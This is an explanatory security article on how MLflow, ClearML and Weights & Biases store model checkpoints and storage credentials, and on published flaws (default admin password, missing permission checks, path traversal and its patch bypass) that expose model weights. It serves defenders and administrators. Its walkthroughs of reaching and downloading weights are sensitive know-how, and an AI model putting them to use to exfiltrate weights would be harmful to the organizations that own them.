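# Experiment trackers and model registries as routes to model checkpoints

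## What experiment trackers and model registries store

An experiment tracker is a service that records the settings, metrics (such as accuracy and loss) and output files of each machine-learning training run. A model registry is a catalogue of named, versioned models that points to the files of each version. MLflow, ClearML and Weights & Biases (W&B) each offer both in one product, and ZenML, a framework for building training pipelines, overlaps with them. Teams adopt these tools because, after a few dozen runs, people lose track of which settings produced a good model and which folder it is in.

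A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who copies the weights and knows the model's structure can run the model on their own hardware, and the owner has no practical way to take it back. Training code sends the weights through the tracker or records their location in it. An attacker who gets into the tracker may therefore reach the weights without accessing the machines that trained them.

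### One training run, from start to finish

Databricks, the company that created MLflow, publishes a short worked example that trains a small neural network on the iris dataset, a set of flower measurements. The code opens a run, and MLflow gives the run an ID and records its start time. In a team, the code sends these records to a central tracking server, which answers requests from the training code and the web page. MLflow's *Architecture Overview* explains that someone working alone doesn't need the server, because the MLflow library can write directly to a database and a folder on the same computer.

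The records are short text and numbers. MLflow keeps them in a database it calls a backend store. MLflow's *Backend Stores* lists run and model IDs, tags, start and end times, parameters and metrics. In the iris example, the parameters are three layers, the ReLU activation function, the cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. MLflow limits a parameter value to 6,000 characters.

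Every tenth step, the code also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, often with the optimizer state needed to resume training. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a PyTorch tutorial, describes what a checkpoint contains. Its main part is a dictionary that pairs each layer's name with its array of numbers. A checkpoint for resuming training also contains the optimizer's dictionary, the epoch (pass through the data) at which training stopped, and the latest loss. Such a file is often two to three times as large as the model alone. A thief could use the extra data to continue training from where the owner stopped. The dictionary doesn't include the model's code, so whoever loads it must first build a network with matching layers. The tracker's records of layers and settings make that much easier.

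An artifact is any file a run saves through the tracker, such as a checkpoint, a plot or a data sample. The tracker keeps these files in the artifact store, which can be a disk, a file server or a cloud bucket (a rented storage area). MLflow uses a separate store because weight files are too large for the database and people read them less often than metrics, so cheap bulk storage suits them better. The database keeps the files' address. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* describes an `artifact_uri` field, which MLflow fills in automatically for each run so that users can find the files of old runs.

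The iris run in Databricks' *Track and compare models using MLflow Logged Models* produces 11 checkpoints, one at step 0 and one at every tenth step up to 100. MLflow 3 creates a separate record for each checkpoint, with its own metrics. A few lines of code then sort the checkpoints by accuracy. In the sample output, each accuracy figure appears with a run ID, a model ID, the dataset's name and a digest (a short fingerprint of the data). These are lineage data, which link a model to its run, code, data and storage location.

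In MLflow, a team registers its chosen model under a unique name. The first model registered under that name becomes version 1, the next becomes version 2, and each version links back to the run that produced it. The team can add an alias, a movable label such as "champion" that deployment code looks up instead of a fixed version number. It can also add tags, for instance to mark a version that has passed its checks, and a free-text description of the algorithm and the data.

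Registering a model need not copy its files. W&B describes the link from its registry to an artifact as a pointer, and the files stay where the run put them. According to W&B's *Artifact data privacy and compliance*, only people with access to a project can see its artifact files. But once someone links a version into the registry, members of the organization can view and download it.

Trackers can record checkpoints without anyone choosing to log them. According to ClearML's *Model Registry*, once code creates a task (ClearML's word for a run), ClearML by default records the models that PyTorch, TensorFlow and about ten other frameworks save or load. Developers can restrict this, for example to PyTorch files whose names begin with "final".

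The split between records and files matters most when somebody deletes a run. MLflow keeps both the record and the artifacts of a deleted run, so that users can restore it, until an administrator runs a separate clean-up command. ClearML can delete the artifacts on its file server together with the task if the administrator has set the server's address in the configuration. W&B keeps deleted artifacts for seven days by default. A checkpoint that no longer appears on the web page may therefore still be available to anyone who can read the bucket.

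### The parts of MLflow, ClearML and Weights & Biases

MLflow, ClearML and W&B each have a server, at least one database and a place for files, though they divide the work among these parts differently. The table follows their documentation as of late 2026.

| Platform | Server | Database of records | File storage | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Tracking server, optional for one person on one computer | SQLite by default; also PostgreSQL, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server | Local folder by default; also Amazon S3, Azure, Google Cloud, network drives | The user's organization, or a cloud provider that offers managed MLflow |
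| ClearML | Web server and API server | MongoDB, Elasticsearch, Redis | ClearML's own file server by default; also Amazon S3, Azure, Google Cloud | The user's organization, or ClearML's hosted service |
| Weights & Biases | W&B Server, an application on a Kubernetes cluster | MySQL, with Redis for queues and caching | Google Cloud bucket that W&B manages, or the customer's own bucket | W&B (shared or dedicated cloud), or the customer |

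ClearML uses three databases. Elasticsearch holds metrics and logs, and Redis holds temporary state, according to an answer on ClearML's support forum. MongoDB holds authentication information, among other things, according to *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) by the security company HiddenLayer. W&B's *Self-Managed infrastructure requirements* also lists ClickHouse, an optional database for customers who want certain analysis features.

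A company can use W&B's cloud service and still keep its artifacts in its own bucket, an arrangement W&B calls "bring your own bucket". The artifact files, media and run files then go to the customer's storage, while W&B's central database keeps the experiment logs, console logs, and metadata about users, projects, experiments and artifacts. W&B also offers reference artifacts, for which it stores links to files in the customer's bucket and never receives the files. Both options keep the weights out of W&B's storage, but its database still holds metadata about them.

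### What a tracker offers someone who wants weights

A tracker may store checkpoint files, credentials for accessing them, or a record of their location. These differ in value to an attacker.

In the simplest case, the tracker stores the model files itself, as ClearML's file server does by default. MLflow with default settings writes them to a local folder. In either case, read access to the disk of the machine that holds the files is enough to get the models. ClearML's *Storage* also describes a cache on each machine, into which ClearML downloads models, artifacts and datasets before the code uses them. A researcher who has compared five checkpoints on a laptop may well have all five in its cache folder.

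Larger teams usually keep checkpoints in a cloud bucket, where access depends more on the storage credential than on the server's own disk. An MLflow tracking server can load this credential at start-up, and anyone with access to the server can then access the artifacts it serves with that credential. ClearML reads bucket keys from a configuration file, `clearml.conf`, on each machine that uses the storage. Customers give W&B permission to issue temporary links to files in the bucket. A stolen credential can also give access to more than the tracker's own folder if its permissions are broad. For example, according to MLflow's instructions for storing artifacts with Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, the storage keys have the same permissions as the access token behind them.

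The address MLflow uses to connect to its database can also include a username and password. HiddenLayer found that the open-source ClearML Server kept its users' credentials unencrypted in MongoDB, which puts their other accounts at risk if they reuse a password.

A checkpoint's location does not grant access to the file, but it is still valuable. An organization may have thousands of checkpoints spread over many buckets, most of them from failed experiments or early stages of training, and copying very large files takes time and may attract notice. The registry narrows the search to one name, version and path, and the metrics show which checkpoint performed best. In ClearML, a model's record can include the web address of its weights, as the import function in ClearML's *Model* shows. Without the location, files can be out of reach even on a server that requires no login, as HiddenLayer's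 researchers found on a ClearML file server that had none at the time. Its folder names included each task's random identifier, so the researchers could not work out the path to another team's files without first getting into that team's workspace.

A stolen model's value depends on the model. Protect AI's *AIØD*, a 2023 announcement of two MLflow flaws, put it at potentially millions in revenue for an organization that relies on machine learning for a critical function. Protect AI sells protection for such systems and gave no calculation, so the figure is only a rough indication. Its count of exposed installations is more useful. A scan found more than 800 organizations, some of them in the Fortune 500, with MLflow reachable from the public internet. The count does not show which of them kept valuable weights there.

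### Flaws in the server and flaws in the client library

Security researchers refer to a software vulnerability by its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2023-1177, one of the two that Protect AI announced. An advisory usually accompanies the CVE, describing the flaw and naming the version that fixes it. Most CVEs also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

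The CVSS base score, the number that advisories normally print, reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs an account or a victim's cooperation, and how badly it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. It does not reflect what a particular installation holds, so a flaw gets the same score on a student's test server as on a server with the keys to a company's best model. An administrator who patches strictly in order of score will miss that difference.

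It also matters whether a flaw is in the server or the client library. All three platforms have both, and people install the client library on laptops and training machines so that their code can reach the server. A server flaw lets an attacker act on the system that holds everyone's records and often everyone's files. The attacker typically needs network access to the server and sometimes an account. One administrator can fix the flaw with a single upgrade.

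An attacker can exploit a flaw in the client library by planting something harmful, such as a doctored file, and waiting for a user's machine to process it. The attacker then gets access to whatever that machine has, including its bucket keys, cached models and the user's login. The fix has to reach every installation of the old package, which in a research group can mean many laptops, notebooks and container images that nobody fully maintains.

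Of the six ClearML flaws that HiddenLayer reported in 2024, two were in the Python package and four were in the server. MLflow has also had flaws in both its client library and its server. CVE-2023-1177 affected the server. CVE-2024-27132, which the software company JFrog found and described in *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), was in the client library and let a malicious configuration file run code on the machine hosting a user's Jupyter notebook, an interactive coding page that many data scientists use. Readers of an MLflow advisory have to check which part it concerns to know whose computers are at risk.

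A clean CVE list doesn't show that a platform is safe. JFrog's researchers examined six popular open-source platforms and reported more than 20 CVEs to various vendors. They distinguished these ordinary programming mistakes from what they called inherent vulnerabilities, which come from a file format or process itself. Their main example is that many model formats can run code as soon as someone loads the file. Because this behavior is intentional, there is usually no CVE to look up or patch to install, and a team with every package up to date can still run an attacker's code by loading a malicious model file.

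## How a checkpoint is saved and fetched, and who holds the storage credential

Saving a checkpoint to a cloud bucket requires write permission, so some machine on the path from the training code to the bucket must hold a storage credential. The team's tracker setup determines which machine that is, and therefore which computers are worth breaking into for the weights.

The simplest storage credential is an access key, an identifier and a secret that work from any computer until the owner revokes them. Cloud providers also offer roles, which are sets of permissions attached to a machine. Software on that machine gets temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service, an address that works only inside the machine. These credentials expire after some hours, and the software gets new ones before then. The account or role a server runs under is its service identity. For Amazon S3,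 a widely used bucket service, MLflow accepts both keys and roles and uses whichever it finds on the machine.

### Proxied access

Under proxied access, the tracking server saves and fetches artifacts for its users with its own storage credential. An MLflow tracking server works this way by default. The training code sends its requests to the server and holds no bucket key. The run's record contains an address that begins with `mlflow-artifacts:/`, which the server translates into the real location in the bucket. A server that keeps files in the default local folder needs no cloud credential.

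The tracking server's credential must grant access to every file that any user might want. Every request reaches the bucket under the same service identity, so the bucket's permission rules can't separate one team from another. Any separation has to come from the tracking server's own checks on its users.

The shared identity also makes downloads harder to trace. S3 doesn't record reads of individual files unless the bucket's owner turns that logging on. With logging on, a download that streams through the server appears as a read by the server's role, from the server's network address. To find out who requested the file, an investigator must match the entry by time with the tracking server's web log, which normally gives the client's network address and the path of the request. Without the web log, a theft looks much like the server's normal reads.

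An administrator can also run two MLflow servers, one for files and one for runs and metrics. MLflow suggests this for busy installations, so that long file transfers don't slow everything else. Separating the servers should also improve security, because the one for runs and metrics then doesn't need the bucket credential.

### Direct access

Under direct access, each client holds a storage credential and reads from and writes to the bucket directly. In MLflow, an administrator chooses this by starting the server with `--no-serve-artifacts` and naming a bucket. The client then contacts the tracking server only for the checkpoint's address. MLflow offers this option because it avoids the overhead of moving large files through the server, but says it "might not be a good practice for access and security governance".

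With direct access, the server often holds a credential too. For Azure and Google storage, MLflow tells users to set up credentials on both the client and the server. For S3, since version 3.15.0, the server signs temporary download links for people who open files on its web page, which requires a credential. A team with direct access may therefore have one credential on the server and another on every researcher's laptop and training machine.

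Switching to proxied access later doesn't remove those copies. MLflow records an experiment's storage location when someone creates the experiment (a named group of runs), and that location stays the same after the switch. Anyone who adds runs to an older experiment therefore still needs a bucket credential. Before revoking the old keys, an administrator has to move people to new experiments.

MLflow can keep artifacts on an FTP file server, whose address may include a password. Under direct access, the experiment's record would include that address, so anyone who can view the experiment could read the password.

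ClearML uses direct access when a team keeps its checkpoints in a cloud bucket. According to ClearML, the `clearml.conf` file on each machine can hold a separate key for each bucket, plus a default key for buckets without their own. For Azure, the file holds a storage account's name and key, and that key opens every container in the account. These keys last until someone replaces them. ClearML can use the machine's role instead, but that setting is off in the sample configuration. People who view bucket files on ClearML's web page also have to enter storage keys there, usually read-only ones.

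Direct access can produce the clearest logs. If each person has their own identity in the cloud account, the bucket's log shows who read the checkpoint, and the bucket's rules can limit that person to one folder. If a group copies a single key onto every machine, the log shows only the key. The UK Ministry of Justice limits access by folder on the MLflow server of its Analytical Platform. To create an experiment, a user lists the people who may use it in a file and adds that file to a code repository. New users receive a password by email. Only the listed people can open the experiment, and they get read and write access to the matching path in S3.

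### Presigned URLs

A presigned URL is a link that grants temporary access to one stored file without a separate login. A server that holds the bucket credential creates the link by signing the file's address, the permitted action and an expiry time, so the client never handles the credential. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* explains that the link uses the credentials of the identity that generated it. If an administrator removes that identity's access to the bucket, its unexpired links stop working too.

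Weights & Biases (W&B) supports bucket access only through pre-signed URLs, which are temporary links to files. According to W&B's *Access BYOB using pre-signed URLs*, a training job or browser requests a link, W&B generates it using its own access to the bucket, and the job or browser uses it to read or write the file. Links for reading last one hour, while links for writing last 24 hours to allow time for uploading large files in parts. W&B issues links only for buckets that the user's teams can access.

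By default, W&B keeps the files in a bucket that it manages, so the customer's machines need only a W&B login. If a customer brings their own bucket, W&B still signs the links, and the customer has to give it access to the bucket. For a bucket at CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, the customer writes a policy that must let a W&B identity read, write, delete and list files. On W&B's shared cloud service, that identity is the same for every customer, and the policy must also include the customer's organization ID, presumably to keep customers' requests apart.

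On Azure, a customer can either supply the storage account's key or give a role permission to read and write data across the whole account. A separate storage account for W&B would keep that permission from covering unrelated files. A customer who owns the bucket can cut off W&B's access at any time, but W&B can read the checkpoints until then. Customers who run W&B on their own cluster normally hold the signing credential themselves.

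A team with its own bucket may still be able to access other teams' files. In W&B's example, a team called Kappa uses the organization's shared bucket and a team called Omega has its own. Omega can access Kappa's files, but Kappa can't access Omega's. To keep Omega out, the organization has to give Kappa its own bucket too. A team's storage can't be changed after the team is created, so administrators have to decide this when they create it.

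Anyone who copies a presigned URL from a log or chat message can use it until it expires, so W&B recommends that customers restrict the networks from which the links work. S3 checks the expiry time when a request begins, so a download that starts in the last minute can finish after the URL expires.

A download through a signed link appears in the bucket's log under the identity that signed the link, along with the client's network address. S3 also records whether the signature was in the link or in a request header, which helps an investigator tell these downloads from direct access. W&B adds the requester's username to the link, so the username also appears in any log that keeps the full link. W&B recommends using the bucket's log together with W&B's audit log.

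MLflow also issues presigned URLs, and its download links last 300 seconds by default. An administrator can make presigned URLs compulsory for run and model files, though so far only with S3-compatible storage. The server then rejects requests to transfer these files through it, but it still handles listing and deletion and holds the credential that signs the URLs.

When a team logs only a link to a checkpoint, as with W&B's reference artifacts or a ClearML model registered by its web address, the machine that loads the checkpoint needs its own storage credential, as it does under direct access. MLflow's registry also accepts an address as a model's source. Administrators can set a pattern that limits which buckets the address may point to, but MLflow sets none by default.

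### ClearML's file server

ClearML's file server writes to its own disk, so it needs no cloud credential. Artifacts that code explicitly uploads go there unless the settings specify another destination.

When ClearML records a checkpoint automatically and nobody has set a destination for it, ClearML saves only the file's path and leaves the file on the training machine. A ClearML server may therefore list checkpoints that it has never stored. The `default_output_uri` setting, described in ClearML's *Configuration File*, gives the library a place to upload these checkpoints, and developers can also name a destination in their code.

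ClearML's file server has required a login token since server version 1.16.0. The Python library obtains the token for the user, and a browser keeps it in a cookie. Older versions left the file server open even when the team had set up a login for the web page. In ClearML's example for a server with its own subdomains, the cookie is set to last 99,999,999,999 seconds (more than 3,000 years), so it lasts as long as the browser allows, though the token inside may expire sooner.

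When code uploads a model to the file server, ClearML saves the file's full web address in the model's record. A logged-in user who can read that record therefore has both the address and the token needed to fetch the file. The file comes from the server's own disk, so any record of the download would be in the file server's logs, not a cloud provider's.

### Other credentials in and around the tracker

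Trackers and the machines that use them hold other credentials besides the ones for storage. The table shows where each one usually is.

| Credential | Usual location | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| User's API key or password | `clearml.conf` for ClearML, environment variables for MLflow, a login file in the home folder for W&B | The projects and files that user can see |
| Database password | The command or settings that start the tracking server | Run records, including the addresses of checkpoints |
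| Model-provider key | MLflow's AI gateway | The organization's paid account with the provider |
| Git password | `clearml.conf` | Source code |
| Token-signing secret | ClearML Server's settings | Valid login tokens, which its holder can create |
| Service identity's credentials | The metadata service of the server's cloud machine | Everything the role permits, often including the artifact store |

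A single `clearml.conf` on a researcher's laptop can contain the ClearML API key, the bucket keys and the Git password. Anyone who copies the file can find the best checkpoint, download it and get the code that defines the model's structure. ClearML's paid Enterprise plan has a vault that keeps such settings on the server, which leaves fewer copies on laptops but makes the server more valuable to an attacker.

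MLflow's examples put the database password in the command that starts the server. On a shared Linux machine, other users can often read the commands of running programs, so the password may be visible to people without an MLflow account.

MLflow's AI gateway forwards requests to companies that sell access to language models. It keeps the organization's keys for those companies in one place, so users don't need their own. Someone who stole one of these keys could run up charges, but couldn't use it to open the team's own storage bucket.

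The service identity often has the widest permissions. Under proxied access it must be able to read and write the artifact store, and administrators sometimes give it more access than that. Any program on the machine can normally get the role's credentials from the metadata service, so an attacker may not need to find a saved key, as the section on request forgery explains.

### A 140 GB checkpoint under proxied access

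Suppose a team runs MLflow on a cloud machine, with its artifacts in S3 and MLflow's built-in login turned on. A training job on another machine finishes and saves a 140 GB checkpoint.

The job first has to reach the MLflow server. By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, so the administrator must already have opened it to the network. Since version 3.5.0, the server also checks that each request names an approved host, which stops a malicious website from using a visitor's browser to reach an internal server.

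The server then checks the username and password, which the job reads from environment variables. It also checks that this user is allowed to edit the run's experiment.

The MLflow client splits files of 500 MB or more into 100 MB parts when the storage supports it, so this checkpoint becomes about 1,400 parts. The server opens a multipart upload in S3, and S3 checks that the server's service identity may write to that path. The server then signs one link for each part without contacting S3.

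The job sends the parts straight to S3 with these links. S3 checks each link's signature and expiry time, and whether the service identity still has permission to write. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about 19 minutes. MLflow publishes a lifetime for its download links but not for these upload links. After the transfer, the server completes the upload, and S3 checks the service identity again.

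S3 has now checked about 1,402 requests, all against the permissions of the service identity. Only the tracking server has checked the researcher. If the bucket's owner has turned on logging, the log entries for the parts show the training machine's network address but list the server's role.

If a team deletes an S3 bucket, a stranger can sometimes create a new one with the same name, and MLflow would then send the team's checkpoints there. An administrator can prevent this by giving MLflow the account number of the bucket's owner, so that S3 rejects any request to a bucket that belongs to a different account.

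Later, a colleague clicks the download button on the web page. The server checks the colleague's login and permission to read the experiment. By default, MLflow's built-in login lets every user read all experiments, so the colleague need not belong to the project. The server then signs a link that lasts 300 seconds. A 19-minute download can still finish because the request begins before the link expires. The bucket's log shows the server's role and the colleague's network address, but not the colleague's name. If the colleague downloads the file in Python instead, the file streams through the tracking server unless they have turned on direct transfers for downloads.

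If the administrator had left MLflow's login off, MLflow would not have checked the researcher or the colleague. S3 would still have accepted every request, because the service identity would have had the same permissions.

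## Servers that require no login, or accept a known one

If a team leaves MLflow's login off and opens the server to a network, anyone on that network can download the team's models through the ordinary web page, without a password or a software flaw. Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023) lists the steps: open a run, open its artifacts, select the model and click download. A visitor could also take any training data the team kept in the tracker. The web page displayed full file paths and bucket addresses, which an attacker could use to look for more files.

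Protect AI also released a script that downloads every artifact on an MLflow server, so that companies could test their own servers. MLflow had no built-in login at the time, so teams that wanted one had to add it, for example with a reverse proxy, a web server that sits in front of another and forwards only the requests it accepts.

### What MLflow checks by default

As of late 2026, MLflow servers still don't require a login by default. Their main protection is that they accept connections only from the machine they run on. A team has to change that setting to share a server, and according to MLflow, running one in a container (an isolated software package) typically requires the same change. Any computer that can reach the server can then list, download and delete its models.

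The approved-host check that MLflow added in version 3.5.0 tests the server address named in a request, not who sent it, so it doesn't prevent this. According to MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure*, the default list of approved hosts includes private addresses, the kind that internal networks use. So a computer inside the company passes the check if it uses the server's private address.

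The check does help against malicious websites. Up to version 3.4.0, an attacker could make a website's name point to an internal MLflow server, so that a visitor's browser treated the two as the same site. The website could then read, change and delete experiments, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package*, a list of published MLflow flaws. Contrast Security, a software security company, described a similar attack that works even on servers that accept connections only from a developer's own machine. After the developer visits the attacker's web page, the results of the next run go to an S3 bucket, and the attacker gets the model and its training data.

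### The optional login and its default password

By version 2.9.0, MLflow had an optional login called basic-auth, which an administrator turns on when starting the server. Users then need a username and password, and the server checks their permission for each experiment and registered model. The permission levels are none, read, edit and full control. Whoever creates an experiment gets full control of it and can share it with others.

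Every user can read everything by default, as in the example of the 140 GB checkpoint. An administrator can set the default to no permissions, and for a team with valuable weights this setting matters about as much as the login.

MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* explains that the server doesn't limit login attempts. MLflow also lets users save their password in an unencrypted file in their home folder. In version 2.18, an administrator could create an account with no password, which MLflow fixed in 2.19.0.

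When a team first turns on the login, MLflow creates an administrator account that can open every model and manage every other user. The default username and password are in a configuration file in the public source code and in the documentation, so anyone can log in with them if the team keeps the default password.

A researcher reported the default password flaw to MLflow in October 2025, and the advisory followed in February 2026, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and lists 3.8.0rc0, a pre-release version, as the fix. But upgrading didn't remove the password. In *The Password Was “password1234”. It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose*, Gopinath (2026) found it still in the source code in April 2026, and MLflow's documentation still listed it in June.

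The maintainers replied to Gopinath, "We don't consider this a remote vulnerability." They argued that an administrator has to turn on the login and then skip the documented step of setting a new password. They agreed to add a warning when the server starts with the default password, and added it in version 3.12.0. Gopinath objected to their view of the score because an attacker who uses a published password needs no prior access, which seems right. The maintainers are also right that an administrator can prevent the problem in a minute, but a warning in a server's log is easy to miss, and the server still starts with the default password.

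*HTB* (0xdf, 2026), a write-up of a hacking exercise, describes logging in to an MLflow server with example credentials from MLflow's documentation and then replacing a stored model. The machine was deliberately vulnerable, so this isn't evidence of a real theft, but it shows how little skill logging in this way takes.

### Requests that skipped the permission check

A server with basic-auth has to check permissions on every kind of request it accepts. In 2026, researchers published several cases in which MLflow did not check them.

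Two of them gave access to model files. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33866* (2026), one of the server's download addresses didn't check permissions in versions up to 3.10.1, so a user with no access to an experiment could still get its saved models. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69148* describes the other, which involved the model registry. A user could register a model version that pointed to another person's run, then download that run's private files through the registry, because the server didn't check whether the user was allowed to read the run. The patch adds this check.

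These two flaws mattered only to teams that had restricted users' read access, because by default every user could already download every model. OSV lists CVE-2026-33866 with a medium score of 5.3, but for teams that relied on those restrictions, the flaw gave direct access to the weights.

A third gap, present up to version 3.9.0, let any logged-in user list all model versions on the server, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-2734*.

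Another gap was that requests for multipart uploads skipped the permission check, so a user could replace artifacts that belonged to someone else, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.10.0. The flaw scores 9.0, partly because a replaced model can run the attacker's code when a colleague loads it, as a later section explains.

Exploiting most of these gaps requires an account, but exploiting CVE-2026-2652 didn't. MLflow's server combines two web frameworks, Flask and FastAPI, which handle logins differently. The FastAPI login check covered only requests to the AI gateway, as TuxCare's *CVE-2026-2652* explains, so someone without an account could submit background jobs to the server, read their results and cancel them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), which covers the same job requests, this worked only if the administrator had turned on job execution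 and approved at least one job. Depending on what the approved jobs did, the attacker might be able to run code on the server, which often holds the bucket credential. TuxCare lists version 3.10.0 as the fix.

The gap in MLflow's tracing features is less useful for stealing weights. Traces are step-by-step records of how an application used a model, and assessments are ratings attached to them. With basic-auth on, any logged-in user could read traces and add assessments, even in experiments where an administrator had given that user no access. GCVE's *CVE-2025-15381* (2026) lists two severity scores, 8.1 and 7.1, because the assessors disagreed about how much the exposed information mattered. As of November 2026 the record named no fixed version, so administrators can't tell from it whether upgrading helps. Teams that put sensitive prompts or data through traced applications should assume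 that every user can read them.

### ClearML's open file server

Before version 1.16.0, ClearML's file server didn't check who sent a request, a flaw HiddenLayer reported as CVE-2024-24592. Anyone who could connect to the server could upload files, and anyone who also knew a file's path could download, replace or delete that file.

The random task identifier in the path was in effect the file's only password. It was a weak one because it appeared in web addresses that people could copy into messages and notes, and it didn't change when someone left the team. HiddenLayer found another flaw that could give an attacker access to a team's workspace, where the identifiers were visible.

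ClearML's web page shows each file's size and checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. After someone replaced a file directly on the file server, the page still showed the old size and checksum, so a colleague looking up a checkpoint there would see nothing different. Comparing the displayed checksum with one calculated from the downloaded file would reveal the change.

An attacker could also use the server to host malware or stolen data at the owner's expense. The flaw did not affect checkpoints that a team kept in a cloud bucket, because those were not on the file server.

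The CVE record, as shown in *Allegro AI ClearML Fileserver Unauthenticated File Access* (2024), gives a score of 9.8, lists "all versions" as affected and names no fixed release. An administrator who reads only this record won't learn that upgrading to 1.16.0 or later adds the login check.

### How many servers were exposed

In 2023, Protect AI counted more than 800 organizations with a publicly accessible MLflow installation. It didn't publish the details of its scan, but its guide for testers suggested searching for MLflow's web page on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. A server behind a separate login page would usually not show up in such a search, so if Protect AI counted this way, most of those installations probably had no login. Protect AI also reported that seven in ten of the public installations whose configuration it reviewed kept their files in Amazon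 S3. Those servers probably held S3 credentials.

In early 2024, HiddenLayer researchers searched Shodan for ClearML's page title and got 179 results. Of the servers they could reach, 19% had no login for the web page. That is at most 34 servers, since some of the 179 may have been offline. Other servers let anyone register an account, but HiddenLayer didn't count them.

Both counts are out of date, because MLflow has since added a login and ClearML now requires one for its file server. The counts also leave out servers on internal networks, where most companies would put a tracker.

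### One compromised laptop on a trusted network

MLflow's maintainers let the administrator decide who can reach the server. In 2023, after the first serious file-access flaws, they advised users to limit who can send it requests, such as through a private cloud network, a list of approved addresses or a login layer in front of the server. For production servers, they now recommend a reverse proxy or a VPN (an encrypted connection into a private network). HiddenLayer noted that ClearML's documentation also warns that a secure installation takes extra steps.

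Restricting a server to the internal network is common for internal tools, and it keeps out strangers on the internet. Protect AI objected in 2023 that a successful phishing email puts the attacker inside the network. The table shows which models an attacker who controls one employee's laptop could download from an up-to-date MLflow server whose administrator has changed the default password.

| Protection | Laptop of someone who doesn't use MLflow | Laptop of an MLflow user |
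|---|---|---|
| Internal network or company-wide VPN, no login | All models | All models |
| List of approved addresses, no login | None, if the laptop isn't on the list | All models |
| MLflow login, users can read everything by default | None without a password | All models |
| MLflow login, no permissions by default | None without a password | Models that this user can open |

If the server has neither a login nor a list of approved addresses, an attacker can download the files through an accountant's laptop as easily as through the lead researcher's. The attacker doesn't need to gain more privileges or move to another machine, because the server fetches the files with its own bucket credential.

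If the server requires a login, the attacker has to find or guess a password. The password may be on an MLflow user's laptop, in the unencrypted file in the home folder or in an environment variable. An attacker on any other laptop can keep guessing, since the server doesn't limit attempts. In the last row, one stolen password opens only that user's projects, provided the server has the fixes for the permission gaps.

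The maintainers also advised in 2023, in guidance that GitLab reproduces, restricting the server's cloud credential to files related to MLflow. This protects everything else in the company's cloud account, but not the checkpoints, because the server needs to read them.

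## Path traversal and file-read flaws in MLflow

An MLflow server checks which files a request may access, separately from any login that controls who may send requests. From 2023 to 2026, researchers kept finding requests that got past the file checks. Some returned private keys from the server's disk, and others overwrote or deleted files.

### How a request leaves its folder

Path traversal is a flaw that lets a request name files outside the folder a server is supposed to expose. Suppose a website keeps its pictures in `/srv/photos`. When a visitor asks for `cat.jpg`, the program joins the folder path and the filename and sends `/srv/photos/cat.jpg`. In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above", so a visitor who asks for `../notes.txt` gets `/srv/notes.txt`. This happens because the program doesn't check that the joined path is still inside the photo folder.

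On the photo site, the visitor supplies only a short file name. Teams keep their MLflow artifacts in different places, so MLflow lets users set the location of an experiment's artifacts or a model version's files with a URI, an address that begins with a scheme such as `s3:` or `file:`. In the URI `https://example.org/photos/cat.jpg?size=small#top`, the host is `example.org`, the path is `/photos/cat.jpg`, the query is `size=small`, and the fragment is `top`. A URI can also contain encoded characters, such as `%20` for a space, which a program has to decode before use.

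Most of the flaws below arose because MLflow checked a URI with one piece of code and later converted it to a file path with another, and the two sometimes parsed it differently. For example, the check might cover only the path while the later code also used the fragment, or one might decode the URI once and the other twice. An attacker could then write a URI that passed the check but led to a file elsewhere on the server.

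### The first flaws and their bypasses in 2023

Protect AI found CVE-2023-1177 by watching the requests that MLflow's web page sends. The form for registering a model asks for little more than a name, but the request it sent also contained the location of the model's files. The server stored whatever location it received, including a folder on its own disk.

MLflow's documented endpoint for downloading a run's files rejected paths that used ".." to leave the run's folder. An undocumented endpoint for downloading registered models' files simply joined the stored location to a file name. An attacker who had already chosen that location did not need ".." to reach the files there, so the same kind of check would not have stopped them.

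An attacker could read any file that the server's user account could read, without logging in. OSV's *GHSA-xg73-94fp-g449* (2023), which carries the maintainers' advisory, also covers files in remote storage that the server could access. For many teams, that storage includes the bucket that holds their checkpoints. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, and MLflow fixed it in version 2.2.1, released on March 2, 2023. The managed MLflow services of Databricks and Microsoft Azure were not affected, because they don't use the open-source server commands.

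The release notes for MLflow 2.2.1 didn't mention a security fix, according to a news report that Protect AI reproduces. The public announcement came three weeks later. Administrators who relied on release notes to decide when to upgrade had no reason to hurry during those three weeks.

Protect AI announced CVE-2023-1176 at the same time, but it was much less severe. It let an attacker find out whether a file existed on the server, but not read it. OSV's *GHSA-wp72-7hj9-5265* (2023) gives it a score of 3.3. The maintainers' advisory, as GitLab reproduces it, lists version 2.2.1 as the fix, while Protect AI lists 2.2.2. Version 2.2.2 includes the fix on either account.

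Four days after the announcement, a researcher reported a way around the first fix, which checked for locations that began with a slash, as full paths do on Linux and Mac. Protect AI explains that putting a dot before the slash bypassed the check and made the whole disk readable again.

*Disallow using a file URI as model version source*, a change by the MLflow developer harupy, then took a broader approach and stopped users from giving a folder on the server as the source of a model version. An administrator can allow it again with a setting, and a reviewer asked for a warning in the code that doing so can expose any file on the disk. The change also corrected the function that decides whether an address is local, which had treated every address with a host name as remote, even if the host was the server itself. The reviewer noticed that the corrected version still missed 127.0.0.1, the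 numeric address a computer uses for itself, and harupy added it.

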